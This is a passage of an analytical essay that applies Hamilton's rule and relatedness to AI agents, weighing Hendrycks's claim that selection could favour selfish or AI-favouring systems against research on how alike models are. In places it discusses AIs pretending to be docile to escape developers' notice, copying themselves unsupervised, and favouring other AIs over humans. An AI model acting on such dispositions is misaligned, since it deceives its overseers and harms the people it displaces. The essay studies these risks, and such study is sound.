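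Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The airline Pan Am collapsed after legal settlements over the Lockerbie bombing. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its designers understand its inner workings poorly. They add that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance operates. But the history of breeding gives some support to Hendrycks, since Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties often turned poisonous although nobody had selected for poison. Darwin had an intermediate category, "unconscious selection", for people who favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. A market that rewards agents for completing tasks could change their dispositions towards other agents in this way.

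Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system might escape the breeder's notice by pretending to be docile, but they reply that a system with a motive to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without prompting developers to act. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied and competed for computing power, natural selection could act on them as it does on feral animals. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the article, Boudry (2025) says that reading Hendrycks made him take such scenarios more seriously. He also admits that domestication can be superficial, as when dogs bite.

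The dispute does not settle how strongly selection acts on any particular disposition. Neither does Hamilton's rule, which gives only the direction of selection, and only once we know the costs, the benefits and the competitors.

### Why common features give no relatedness

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, suggests several reasons why the models make similar errors. They all learned from large parts of the public internet, their developers adjusted them to match human ratings of helpful answers, and they use the same basic architecture, the transformer.

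If every competing system has these features, they are fixed traits, so relatedness is undefined for them and selection among the systems cannot make them more or less common. This holds whether the features account for half of a model's behaviour or nearly all of it, just as near-identical genomes were no reason to expect altruism among Dawkins's lizards.

A fixed disposition can matter a great deal in practice. If every agent habitually deferred to other AI systems, people could not rely on the agents' independence. Hamilton's rule concerns whether such a habit would persist once agents without it appeared. If agents with the habit were copied less as a result, selection would remove it, just as it would remove universal altruism, unless developers kept restoring it.

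What gives relatedness is therefore whatever still differs among the competitors. Consider a market of 100 AI agents from three model families, with no humans in the reference population. Family A has 50 agents, B has 30 and C has 20. The chance that an agent has a certain disposition is 95 per cent in A, 90 per cent in B and 85 per cent in C. The average is

(0.50 × 95) + (0.30 × 90) + (0.20 × 85) = 91.5 per cent

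An agent that has the disposition scores 1, so its relatedness to a random member of another group is that group's frequency minus 0.915, divided by 0.085. (The 100 agents stand for a much larger market, so we can ignore the small correction for the fact that an agent is not its own partner.)

| Family | Agents | Chance that a member has the disposition | A carrier's relatedness to a random member |
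|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 0.41 |
| B | 30 | 90% | −0.18 |
| C | 20 | 85% | −0.76 |

A carrier in family A matches a random agent in family C 85 per cent of the time, but the relatedness between them is strongly negative because the average match rate across the market is 91.5 per cent and C's is the lowest. If carriers direct help to family A, the disposition spreads when the benefit is more than about 2.4 times the cost. If they instead harm family C, it spreads when the harm is more than about 1.3 times the cost. Harming C can spread the disposition because an agent lost from C has it with a probability of 85 per cent, whereas a replacement drawn from the whole market has it with a probability of 91.5 per cent.

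The last column is the same for carriers in every family, since each carrier scores 1 and the recipients' frequencies don't depend on who is helping. For this disposition, a carrier in C is more closely related to a random agent in A than to a random agent in its own family. So the 0.41 doesn't mean that selection favours loyalty to one's own family in general. If all carriers helped their own families, about 91.7 per cent of recipients would have the disposition, hardly more than the average. Relatedness would be 0.02, and the benefit would have to be 51 times the cost for selection to favour helping.

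The figures also depend on which systems are competing. If A's developer withdrew it from the market, the average for B and C would be 88 per cent. A carrier's relatedness to B would rise from −0.18 to 0.17, although B's agents had not changed, and its relatedness to C would be −0.25. Adding humans to the reference population would move the zero point again.

The example assumes that customers have fine-tuned or instructed the agents in each family differently. If all members of a family ran the same weights on the same instructions, the whole family would tend to have the disposition or lack it. If A and B had it and C did not, the average would be 80 per cent, and a carrier in A would have a relatedness of 1 to both A and B and of −4 to C. A and B would be clones with respect to this disposition, even if rival companies had built them.

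### Measuring how alike models are

To apply the formula to real systems, researchers would need to know how common a disposition is among competing agents. They have mostly measured how often models give the same answers, which is easier. These measurements are hard to interpret because two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of chance-adjusted agreement:

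(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues adapted their measure from an earlier one based only on whether both models were right or both wrong. Under the earlier measure, two models that were always wrong in different ways would count as perfectly alike. The new measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, so a model that barely prefers an answer counts differently from one that is almost certain of it. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities.

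Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracy as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two such models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, the chance that both are right is 0.64 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.04. When both are wrong, they pick the same option one time in three, so expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If the real models agree on 80 per cent of the questions, the adjusted score is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

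This has the same form as relatedness. Observed agreement corresponds to the recipient's frequency, expected agreement to the population average, and a perfect match scores 1. But the average in Hamilton's rule comes from competitors, while the calculation above doesn't depend on what any third model does. The table shows how the same pair would score with different zero points.

| Zero point | Agreement at the zero point | Score for a pair that agrees on 80% |
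|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 |
| Independent models that are 80% accurate | 65.3% | 0.42 |
| Competitors that agree with the model on 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Competitors that agree with the model on 85% | 85% | −0.33 |

Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 language models, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and models with a different architecture called Mamba did not seem to add much variety.

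This is worrying for the safety question Goel and colleagues asked, because a model that checks another model's work may miss the same errors. But the models are not necessarily becoming more related in Hamilton's sense. Suppose that models of one family agree 70 per cent of the time, while the average pair of competitors agrees 60 per cent of the time. Measured against that average, the family scores 0.25. If the family's agreement later rises to 85 per cent and the average to 80 per cent, the family still scores 0.25, even though all the models have become more alike.

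### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, against one-third for random guessing among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42.3 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for guessing. If we adjust these rates for chance, with random guessing as the zero point, they become 0.40 and 0.34.

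Guessing is a low benchmark because many models, connected or not, will choose a wrong answer that reflects a common misconception.

The differences between pairs are more informative about relatedness. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 7.6 points more often. Accuracy also mattered, as highly accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Company and architecture labels can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

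Absolute agreement is the right thing to measure for some purposes. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Rejection by every model is just as bad for an applicant when all pairs of models are equally alike.

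*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents that use the same model, and of 0.40 between those of agents that use different models. Ten agents with the same model had about the forecasting power of 1.4 independent forecasters. These correlations account for how often each agent errs, but not for how similar it is to its competitors on average. In a hypothetical market divided equally among four models with these correlations, an agent's average correlation with its competitors would be about 0.47. Relative to that average, agents with the same model would score about 0.40 and agents with different models about −0.13, even though every correlation is positive. These scores are for forecasting errors, and a disposition to help could be distributed quite differently.

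*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events that had since been decided. It measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the questions, and human forecasters would show it too. The study also notes signs that the models had seen some of the outcomes in training, which could raise the correlations further.

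Tieman and Markou come closest to using a population average. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each model every question five times. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They then estimated how tempting the wrong answers were from how often the other 36 models agreed on them. A shared popular mistake adds little to a pair's measured similarity, much as a match on a common allele adds little to an estimate of relatedness from DNA.

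The adjusted scores were mostly modest. Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs by how differently the two models write, measured by how well software could compress their answers together, after allowing for the mix of characters in each. The average score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that write most alike to 0.086 for those that write least alike. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference to the scores. The link with writing patterns was fairly weak (an average rank correlation of −0.22), but it appeared in all ten sets of questions after they allowed for meaning and ability.

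Even the least similar group scored above zero, which could not be true of a whole population measured against its own average. The baseline uses the other models to estimate which wrong answer a model will pick, but it assumes that whether one model fails a question is independent of whether another does. In fact, all models tend to fail the hardest questions, and this shared tendency raises the score. The 38 models are also a research sample, and nobody has shown that they compete for the same users.

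Shared test errors are at best a proxy for relatedness in Hamilton's rule, because relatedness depends on the disposition that causes the helping. Two models might fail the same physics questions and differ completely in how they treat other agents.

### Open-ended answers

Similarity between models is more surprising when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests of this kind and used 100 of them to study more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used software to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared answers on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79 per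 cent of cases. When asked to describe an iPhone case, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI produced several identical phrases.

These are absolute similarities. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to randomly chosen requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. They call this "only a reference for the similarity scale" and say it is not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that similarity is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Two answers to one request share a topic, a language and usually a length, as any two members of a species share most of their genes. The team therefore measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. Such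 pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them were above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original study's threshold for convergence.

Pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the first comparison suggested. They could not tell whether models are more alike than people, because neither study has a usable set of human answers. They tried to collect one but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

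Relatedness requires comparing a model family's similarity to itself with its similarity to the market, but their baseline describes answers with different ideas rather than answers from competitors. The absolute figures suggest that the gap between family and market is small. The similarity among a model's own answers is a little over 0.8, and some pairs of models from different companies reach 0.82.

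Metaphors about time show what subtracting an average would do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of these from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, while 2.3 per cent compared it to a candle. If we treat each image as an allele, two answers that both use a river add only 0.195 to the calculation, because most answers use one, while two that both use a candle add 0.977. Sharing the rare image is therefore much better evidence that two models have something in common that their rivals lack.

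## Whether humans belong in the reference population

So far the market has contained only AI agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks adds people to the comparison and asks whether the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature might also make AIs kind to us. He thinks kin selection would do the opposite, because humans are so different from AIs that preserving us would not help them propagate their own information. "AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us", he writes, so they would tend towards nepotism. He adds that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

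He misstates the rule when he writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". The rule, rb > c, requires the ratio c/b to be smaller than r. If an act costs 1 and gives a benefit of 3, the ratio is one-third, so selection favours it between siblings (r = 1/2) but not between cousins (r = 1/8). His wording implies the reverse. His conclusion follows from the correct inequality, so the slip doesn't affect his argument.

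The comparison with cows is a bigger problem because it concerns absolute similarity, as Washburn's comparison with chimpanzees did. Two AIs could be far more alike than an AI and a person without being related at all in Hamilton's sense. A few lines earlier, Hendrycks correctly attributes kin altruism to relatives' better chance of also carrying the gene. Two random AIs can have a better chance than average of sharing a disposition only if the average includes something other than AIs, so his argument needs humans among the competitors.

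### Adding people to the market

Suppose that 100 people join the market of 100 agents and compete for the same work. The disposition is now a tendency to pass work to an AI when a person would do it equally well. The agents have it at the same rates as before, which average 91.5 per cent, and 5 per cent of the people have it. The average for all 200 is

(0.50 × 91.5) + (0.50 × 5) = 48.25 per cent

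A carrier's relatedness to a random member of any group is that group's frequency minus 0.4825, divided by 0.5175.

| Recipient | Chance of having the disposition | Relatedness, agents only | Relatedness, agents and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 95% | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Family B | 90% | −0.18 | 0.81 |
| Family C | 85% | −0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random agent | 91.5% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Random person | 5% | not applicable | −0.84 |

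Including people in the average changes relatedness even though the agents stay the same. When only agents competed, harming family C could spread the disposition. With people in the average, a carrier is more closely related to a random member of C than full siblings in an ordinary family are to each other, and helping C spreads the disposition if the benefit is more than about 1.4 times the cost. Harming people spreads it if the harm is more than about 1.2 times the cost. Hendrycks's prediction is about nepotism towards AIs in general, so the relevant row is the one for a random agent, where relatedness is 0.84 with people in the average and zero without them.

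The number of people also matters. With ten people, the average is about 83.6 per cent, and a carrier's relatedness is 0.08 to family C and −4.8 to a person. With 900, the average is about 13.7 per cent, and the two relatedness values are 0.83 and −0.10. It isn't obvious how many individuals to count, because a company can start a thousand copies of an agent for one job and stop them a minute later. We could count jobs or hours of work instead, since a job done by an agent is one that a person isn't doing, but then we would need to know whose jobs the agents take.

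### Whose work the agents take

The calculation above assumes that agents and people lose work in proportion to their numbers. Hendrycks describes two kinds of competition that don't fit this assumption. In one, companies hand work to AIs because AIs are cheaper and more reliable than human labour, so people lose work. In the other, companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, so other AIs lose work.

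The method for local competition covers both. With 900 people in the market, a carrier's relatedness is about 0.9 to a random agent and about 0 to a random person. If a is the share of AIs among those who lose work when an agent gains it, the losers' average relatedness to the helper is about 0.9a, and the effective relatedness between AIs is about (0.9 − 0.9a)/(1 − 0.9a).

| Share of AIs among the losers (a) | Effective relatedness between AIs | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
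|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | More than 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | More than 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | More than 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | No benefit is enough |

Effective relatedness changes little until nearly all the losers are AIs. If an agent gives up one job so that another AI can gain three, the disposition to do so spreads as long as AIs make up less than about 94 per cent of the losers. This favours Hendrycks, because modest competition with people seems to be enough for nepotism. A customer-service centre that replaces its staff with agents is close to the first row, while a software company that switches from one coding agent to another is in the last.

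But the table measures the disposition's share of all the work that agents and people do, and nepotism can raise that share while becoming less common among the agents. In the market of 100 agents and 900 people, carriers hold 136.5 of the 1,000 jobs, or 13.65 per cent. Suppose one carrier agent gives up a job, random agents gain three, and two random people lose theirs. On average, carriers among the agents gain a net 1.745 jobs and carriers among the people lose 0.1, so carriers now hold about 13.81 per cent of all jobs. But their share of the agents' jobs has fallen from 91.5 to about 91.42 per cent.

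The fall is due to the agents without the disposition. Like the non-helpers among Dawkins's universal altruists, they benefit from help without giving it, and they benefit just as much even though people did the extra work.

The overall share rises because agents become more numerous and most agents have the disposition. Any trait common among agents and rare among people, such as running on electricity, would spread in the same way. So a rise in the overall share is no evidence that selection favours nepotistic agents over other agents. To predict the next generation of agents, we need the share among agents, because developers build new agents from earlier ones, not from the clerks they replaced. The overall share is a better guide to how much of the economy would favour AIs in the meantime. It could become very large even while nepotism slowly declined among agents, and that would be bad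 for the people who lost their work.

Hendrycks also makes an argument that does not depend on kinship between AIs and people. He argues that groups made up only of AIs would beat mixed groups unless the humans added value, and that competition between groups favours loyalty within them. *Cooperation*, in his later textbook AI Safety Book, lists favouring other AIs over humans among the possible undesirable results of group selection. If companies staffed by loyal agents grow at the expense of companies staffed by indifferent ones, loyalty can spread among AIs. But the relatedness behind this is between agents in one company, measured against agents in all the companies. A company with an even mix of loyal and indifferent agents would gain nothing from favouring AIs over people in this way, because its indifferent agents would share the rewards.

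### Two species with separate gene pools

Biologists have long studied organisms that affect each other's survival but do not share a gene pool. An allele's frequency in fig wasps is its share of the copies of that gene that fig wasps carry. If a disease kills half the fig trees, the wasps may starve, but no wasp gene copies become fig gene copies. Darwin wrote in 1859 that a structure formed for the exclusive good of another species would "annihilate my theory". Organisms often help other species, but most such help benefits the helper or its kin, as when a plant feeds the fungi that bring it nutrients.

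Biologists usually treat relatedness as absent between species. Wade and Drown (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of community interactions*, describe the standard worry that partnerships between species are therefore open to cheats that benefit without contributing, and that without relatedness it is harder to see why cooperation should last. In the simulations of such partnerships on EvoLudo's web page *Mutualisms*, individuals likewise help members of the other species but compete with members of their own to reproduce.

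A kind of relatedness can arise between species. Frank (1994), in *Genetics of mutualism*, analysed cases where individuals genetically inclined to help another species live near members of that species inclined to help them. These spatial correlations act much like relatedness between kin. Frank also found that selection and ecology can create them even when the two species start out distributed independently.

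Wyatt, West and Gardner (2013), in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?*, thought that Frank's model left open how robust the result was, because it did not follow the whole process over time, so they built one that does. *Coevolutionary Adaptation in Mutualisms* (Wyatt, 2014), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, sets out the steps.

The model has an endless row of patches, each with one individual of species A and one of species B. Both species reproduce asexually. An individual either helps its patch mate or does not, and it cannot choose whom to help. An individual that neither helps nor receives help has a fertility of 1. Helping lowers its fertility by c, and having a helpful patch mate raises it by b. In each generation, most individuals leave one identical offspring in the same patch. A few die without doing so, and the two nearest members of the same species,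 one on each side, compete for the vacancy, so an individual never competes with the other species. Each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its fertility.

A lone helper usually loses out to its neighbours. But sometimes a helper of species A shares a patch with a helper of species B, and the two can start a chain of patches with helpers of both species. If b = 8 and c = 0.5, each helper in the chain has a fertility of 8.5, while a non-helper far from the chain has a fertility of 1. When a vacancy opens at the end of the chain, the helper's offspring fills it about 89 per cent of the time.

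The benefit still has to be large, because the two species do not spread in step. If A's helpers get one patch ahead of B's, the A helper at the front has a partner that gives nothing, and its fertility is 0.5. It wins the next vacancy only one time in three. Its partner, a B non-helper, receives help for free and has a fertility of 9. It therefore has a slight edge over the helpers of its own species behind it. For the chain to grow despite this, Wyatt and colleagues found that

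b > 2 + √(8 − 4c + c²)

When c is 0.5, b must exceed 4.5, ignoring mutation. With mutation, a non-helper can appear in the middle of a chain, where it always has a helpful partner. Its descendants multiply there, so the chain has to grow faster than they do. This raises the required benefit to about 7.1 when the cost is close to zero and about 6.4 when the cost is close to 1. A higher cost makes helping easier to evolve because helpers without helpful partners die out faster, so the remaining helpers in the two species are more often found together.

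Wyatt and colleagues found that whether this is altruism towards another species depends on whose genes we count. An individual's fertility and that of its competitors depend on six individuals: itself, its two nearest competitors from its own species, and the patch mates of all three. If we use the genes of both species to explain the individual's success, helping lowers the helper's own fitness, and the effects through its own species alone are not enough for selection to favour helping. Selection favours it only because the recipients tend to have the helping allele of their own species. On this reading, helper and recipient are relatives with respect to helping, and the help is altruism between species.

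We can also count only the genes of the helper's own species. The other species' helpers are there because earlier helpers in the first species sustained them, so we can trace their effects back to those earlier helpers. A helper then gives up some of its own fitness so that its descendants and other relatives will live next to better partners. On this reading, the help is altruism within the species, delivered through the other species. Both readings describe the same process and predict the same outcome.

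Wyatt and colleagues saw reasons both for limiting the reference population to one species and for including the partner species. Members of one species inherit their whole genomes from common ancestors, so their relatedness is about the same across many genes, and selection can build complicated adaptations on it. Relatedness between species may exist only at the genes for helping. But it seems arbitrary to treat one partner as an agent and the other as an instrument when both behave as though they had purposes. Wyatt and colleagues left the choice open, but agreed with Darwin that no trait evolves exclusively for the good of another species, because a trait can always be explained within its own species too.

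Others think we don't need to settle whose genes count. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that an allele for helping spreads if its carriers receive sufficiently more help than non-carriers, whoever provides it. In their example, two alleles, A and B, cause bacteria to make the same useful enzyme in different ways. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs the remaining bacteria, which make no enzyme, with one another. Carriers of A never help other carriers of A, yet both alleles spread until only helpers are left.

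Suppose each allele starts in a quarter of the bacteria, with b = 3 and c = 1. Carriers of A gain a net 2 and the other bacteria average two-thirds, so A spreads. Measured on A itself, relatedness between partners is −1/3, because an A carrier's partner never has A and a third of the other bacteria have a partner that does. Measured on helping, whichever allele causes it, relatedness is 1. Fletcher and Doebeli regard this as altruism without kin selection. Fitting the general form of Hamilton's rule to allele A gives a cost of −2, so A appears to benefit its own carriers. Wyatt and colleagues prefer to base labels such as altruism on genes rather than behaviour, since otherwise an exchange of favours between strangers would qualify.

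The example suggests that AIs and people could count as alike on a disposition if they behaved alike, even though they have different mechanisms for helping. But it doesn't merge the two populations into one. Fletcher and Doebeli apply their condition to two species by comparing how much help cooperative and uncooperative members of species 1 receive from species 2. The comparison is within each species, as it is in the model of Wyatt and colleagues.

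We can therefore measure relatedness between an agent and a person without averaging over agents and people together. It is the chance that a helpful agent's human partner is helpful, minus the same chance for an agent that is not helpful. If 40 per cent of the people who work with helpful agents help them in return, for instance by recommending them, and 10 per cent of those who work with other agents do, relatedness is 0.3. A helpful disposition then spreads among agents when a person's help is worth more than about 3.3 times what the agent gives up by helping.

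If both kinds of agent work with the same mix of people, relatedness is zero. In the market of 100 agents and 100 people, passing work to AIs was common among agents and rare among people, so averaging over both groups together gave a relatedness of −0.84. Averaging each group separately, with random pairing, gives 0. A relatedness of zero gives agents no reason to make sacrifices either to help people or to harm them.

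### Whether shared writing makes one population

The case for separate pools is weaker for AI than for figs and wasps, because AIs learn from what people write. Biologists and philosophers have extended Hamilton's rule to traits that spread by learning. In *Cultural inclusive fitness?*, Birch describes a rule in which r measures cultural similarity. A belief can spread if it leads people to help others who are more likely than average to hold it.

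Birch uses the idea to explain how humans came to live in tribes of thousands, when chimpanzees kill intruders from neighbouring groups. Genetic relatedness between human bands was probably very low, because people moved between them so often. But studies of present-day hunter-gatherers found that people resemble their friends' friends in cooperativeness, even those they have never met. A belief in leaving strangers from the next camp alone would then mostly benefit people who also held it. Birch calls this hypothesis speculative and unconfirmed. The essay also compares human learning to bacteria passing genes to their neighbours, since people learn from many others besides their parents.

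Language models learn habits horizontally from millions of writers, and people now learn habits from language models. When a habit spreads in both directions, the people and AIs that could have it form one population, as bacteria that exchange genes do.

People in such a population would lose ground to AIs in "cultural fitness" rather than in number of children. The book chapter *Cultural Relatedness and Human Social Evolution* distinguishes selection through cultural fitness from selection through reproduction, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* defines cultural fitness as influence on what future minds contain. A clerk who loses her job to an AI agent may raise as many children as before, but no trainee will learn the job from her. Writers compete with AIs for space in the text that later models learn from.

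Suppose a developer's next training set is 80 per cent human writing and 20 per cent AI writing, and the disposition to favour AIs shows up in 5 per cent of the human writing and 91.5 per cent of the AI writing, the rates used above. The average is then 22.3 per cent, and a carrier's relatedness is 0.89 to a random AI source and −0.22 to a random person. The joint average is the right one here because each page of AI text replaces a human page. An AI that gave up something to get more AI text into the set would spread the disposition, as Hendrycks's argument requires.

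This holds only if the model copies what its sources do. A model does not reproduce attitudes in the proportions in which they appear in its training text, and developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses laboratory experiments in which many of culture's orderly features arose without selection, because learners altered what they passed on. If such alterations explain most of culture's order, it argues, the analogy with genes is much weaker. Similarly, a developer's later training may matter more than who wrote the text.

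Researchers have begun to measure how far models have moved from the people they learned from. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 language models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. They placed models and people on ten scales for values such as security, tradition and achievement. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92 per cent of the gap between models and people came from a difference in averages, not in how varied the answers were.

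The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of each model's answers for 21 representative models, and 11 had a smaller spread than any national group. They describe the models' values as a concentrated and idealised core, and attribute this to training text and human ratings that both favour positive attitudes.

On their figures, models look like a separate cluster, but not a uniform one. They also measured each model's distance from the average of all the people surveyed, and compared it with the average distance between people, which was 0.527. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.505. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608, only 15 per cent above the average between people. A small model from Tencent's Hunyuan family was at 0.410, closer to the global average than people typically are to each other. Successive versions of a model family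 also differed, so these distances are likely to go out of date quickly.

To get relatedness from the distance between two groups, we need to know who is in the reference population and how varied each group is. Suppose models and people are equally numerous and equally varied on one scale. The relatedness between two random models is 0.2 if the group averages are one within-group standard deviation apart, 0.5 if they are two apart, and 0.8 if they are four apart. If only the models compete, the reference population excludes people, and the relatedness between two random models is zero however far models are from people. Only differences between models then matter, such as the difference between Gemini and Claude.

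Survey answers are a rough guide to how closely a model resembles humans. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), the usual measures compare answers one question at a time, although a person's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. A model could therefore match the human average on every question and still combine the answers as no human population does, so the paper adds a measure that compares the correlations. Survey answers are also limited because Hamilton's rule is about help that requires the helper to give something up, and a model gives up nothing by answering a question about helping.

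Knowing about human values is also different from having them. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent pairs of countries with how similar their inhabitants' values are in the same survey. Across 903 pairs from 43 countries, the rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. The models have evidently learned something from human writing about how nations differ. But a model can represent Norwegian and Nigerian attitudes accurately without sharing either, as an anthropologist can. Only the attitudes that guide its own behaviour count towards its relatedness to people.

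### People who decide what gets copied

People also decide which AIs get copied, which may be their largest influence on AI dispositions, but this doesn't include them in the population average used to calculate relatedness. A sheep farmer decides which sheep breed, yet nobody includes the farmer when calculating the relatedness between two sheep. Similarly, customers who drop agents for favouring other AIs, and developers who withdraw such agents, increase c in Hamilton's rule without becoming part of the reference population.

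But people's choices can create the kind of correlation Frank described. A manager who prefers dealing with AIs may choose agents that pass work to other AIs, and then send those agents more work. A manager who prefers people may choose agents that pass work to people. If 60 per cent of the agents that favour AIs have a manager who also favours AIs, compared with 20 per cent of other agents, relatedness between agents and managers on this disposition is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An agent that favours AIs can then gain from its manager's favouritism, so the disposition can spread among agents. Agents and managers need not be alike in any other way, and the correlation could just as easily favour agents that are loyal to people.

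Whether such exchanges last depends on what people have to offer. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect us only while AIs gain from it, and points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Relatedness between an agent and its human partner could stay at 0.4 while the benefit b shrank towards zero, and Hamilton's rule would then no longer favour the agent's help.

Hendrycks also warns that people will have less influence over AI behaviour once AIs run the development of new AIs. AIs would then choose which systems succeed, and they could stop penalising favouritism that people had penalised. But the candidates would all be AIs, so the losers would be AIs too, and relatedness would have to be measured against the average among those candidates. An AI choosing its successors could favour its own model family, and the favouritism could spread if members of that family were more alike in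 that disposition than the other candidates. The AI could not favour AIs in general, because every candidate would be an AI.

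## Shared goals and correlated choices

In the cases discussed so far, a disposition to help lasted only if its carriers left more copies than their competitors. But an AI agent could also help another because both want the same outcome, or because it expects the other to make the same choice as itself. Neither reason depends on what gets copied afterwards. Hamilton's inequality describes both cases, but r has a new meaning in each, and its zero point no longer has to be a population average.

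### Shared goals

Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 1 to an agent's goals when the agent holds it. If the hour would be worth 0.9 to those goals in the hands of another AI, the agent's goal overlap with that AI is 0.9. Suppose its overlap with a human is 0.3. When the other AI gets an hour, somebody else would usually have had it otherwise, so the agent gains only the difference between its overlaps with the two holders. If a human would have had the hour, the gain is 0.6.

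| Who gets the hour | Who would otherwise have had it | Gain to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI | A human | 0.6 |
| Another AI | An equally similar AI | 0 |
| Another AI | Nobody | 0.9 |
| A human | Another AI | −0.6 |
| A human | Nobody | 0.3 |

If the agent has to give something up, Krupp's calculation for displaced competitors applies, with goal overlap in place of relatedness. Suppose the agent gives up one hour so that another AI, with which it has a goal overlap of 0.9, gains three hours, and two others lose an hour each. The recipient's gain is worth 2.7 hours to the agent. If the losers are humans, with an overlap of 0.3, the agent has a net gain of 2.7 − 1 − 0.6 = 1.1. If they are AIs with an overlap of 0.9, it has a net loss of 0.1. Favouritism towards AIs could therefore arise without any selection for it, but only when the losers are human.

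Shared goals work differently from shared genes when helping one agent takes nothing from another. Selection subtracts the average similarity even in a growing population, but an agent that wants diseases cured has no reason to subtract the average overlap. If the three hours come from machines that would otherwise have stood idle, the agent gains 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 by giving up one hour, even if every agent in the world overlaps with it by 0.9. It therefore makes sense for the agent to help anyone, a behavior that selection eliminates. The subtraction returns if the goal is itself about shares, such as winning the largest part of a market.

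Similar agents need not have overlapping goals. Two copies of a shopping agent, each told to find the lowest price for its own customer, may have identical weights and nearly identical instructions. But if only one discounted ticket is left, neither gains when the other gets it. A doctor and an AI treating the same patient may have goals that overlap almost completely, although they have little else in common. Agents that act on a shared goal can still be selected against. If developers copy whichever agents finish the most work of their own, agents that spend time helping others will become rarer, however much good their help does.

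### Robots with assigned relatedness

Engineers can write the overlap into a machine directly. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces offspring with productivity, which in its main example is how fast a robot approaches its destination. One robot's relatedness to another is the importance of the other's task divided by the importance of its own. The paper describes biological relatedness as the probability that two organisms share the same genes, the definition that Washburn attacked, but its design doesn't depend on that definition.

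They simulated two robots that had to swap places while keeping their distance from each other. Robots that simply headed for their destinations would meet in the middle and get stuck. When each robot also considered its effect on the other and gave both tasks equal importance, they got past each other. When the blue robot's task was less important than the red one's, the blue robot backed away from its destination and took the longer way round.

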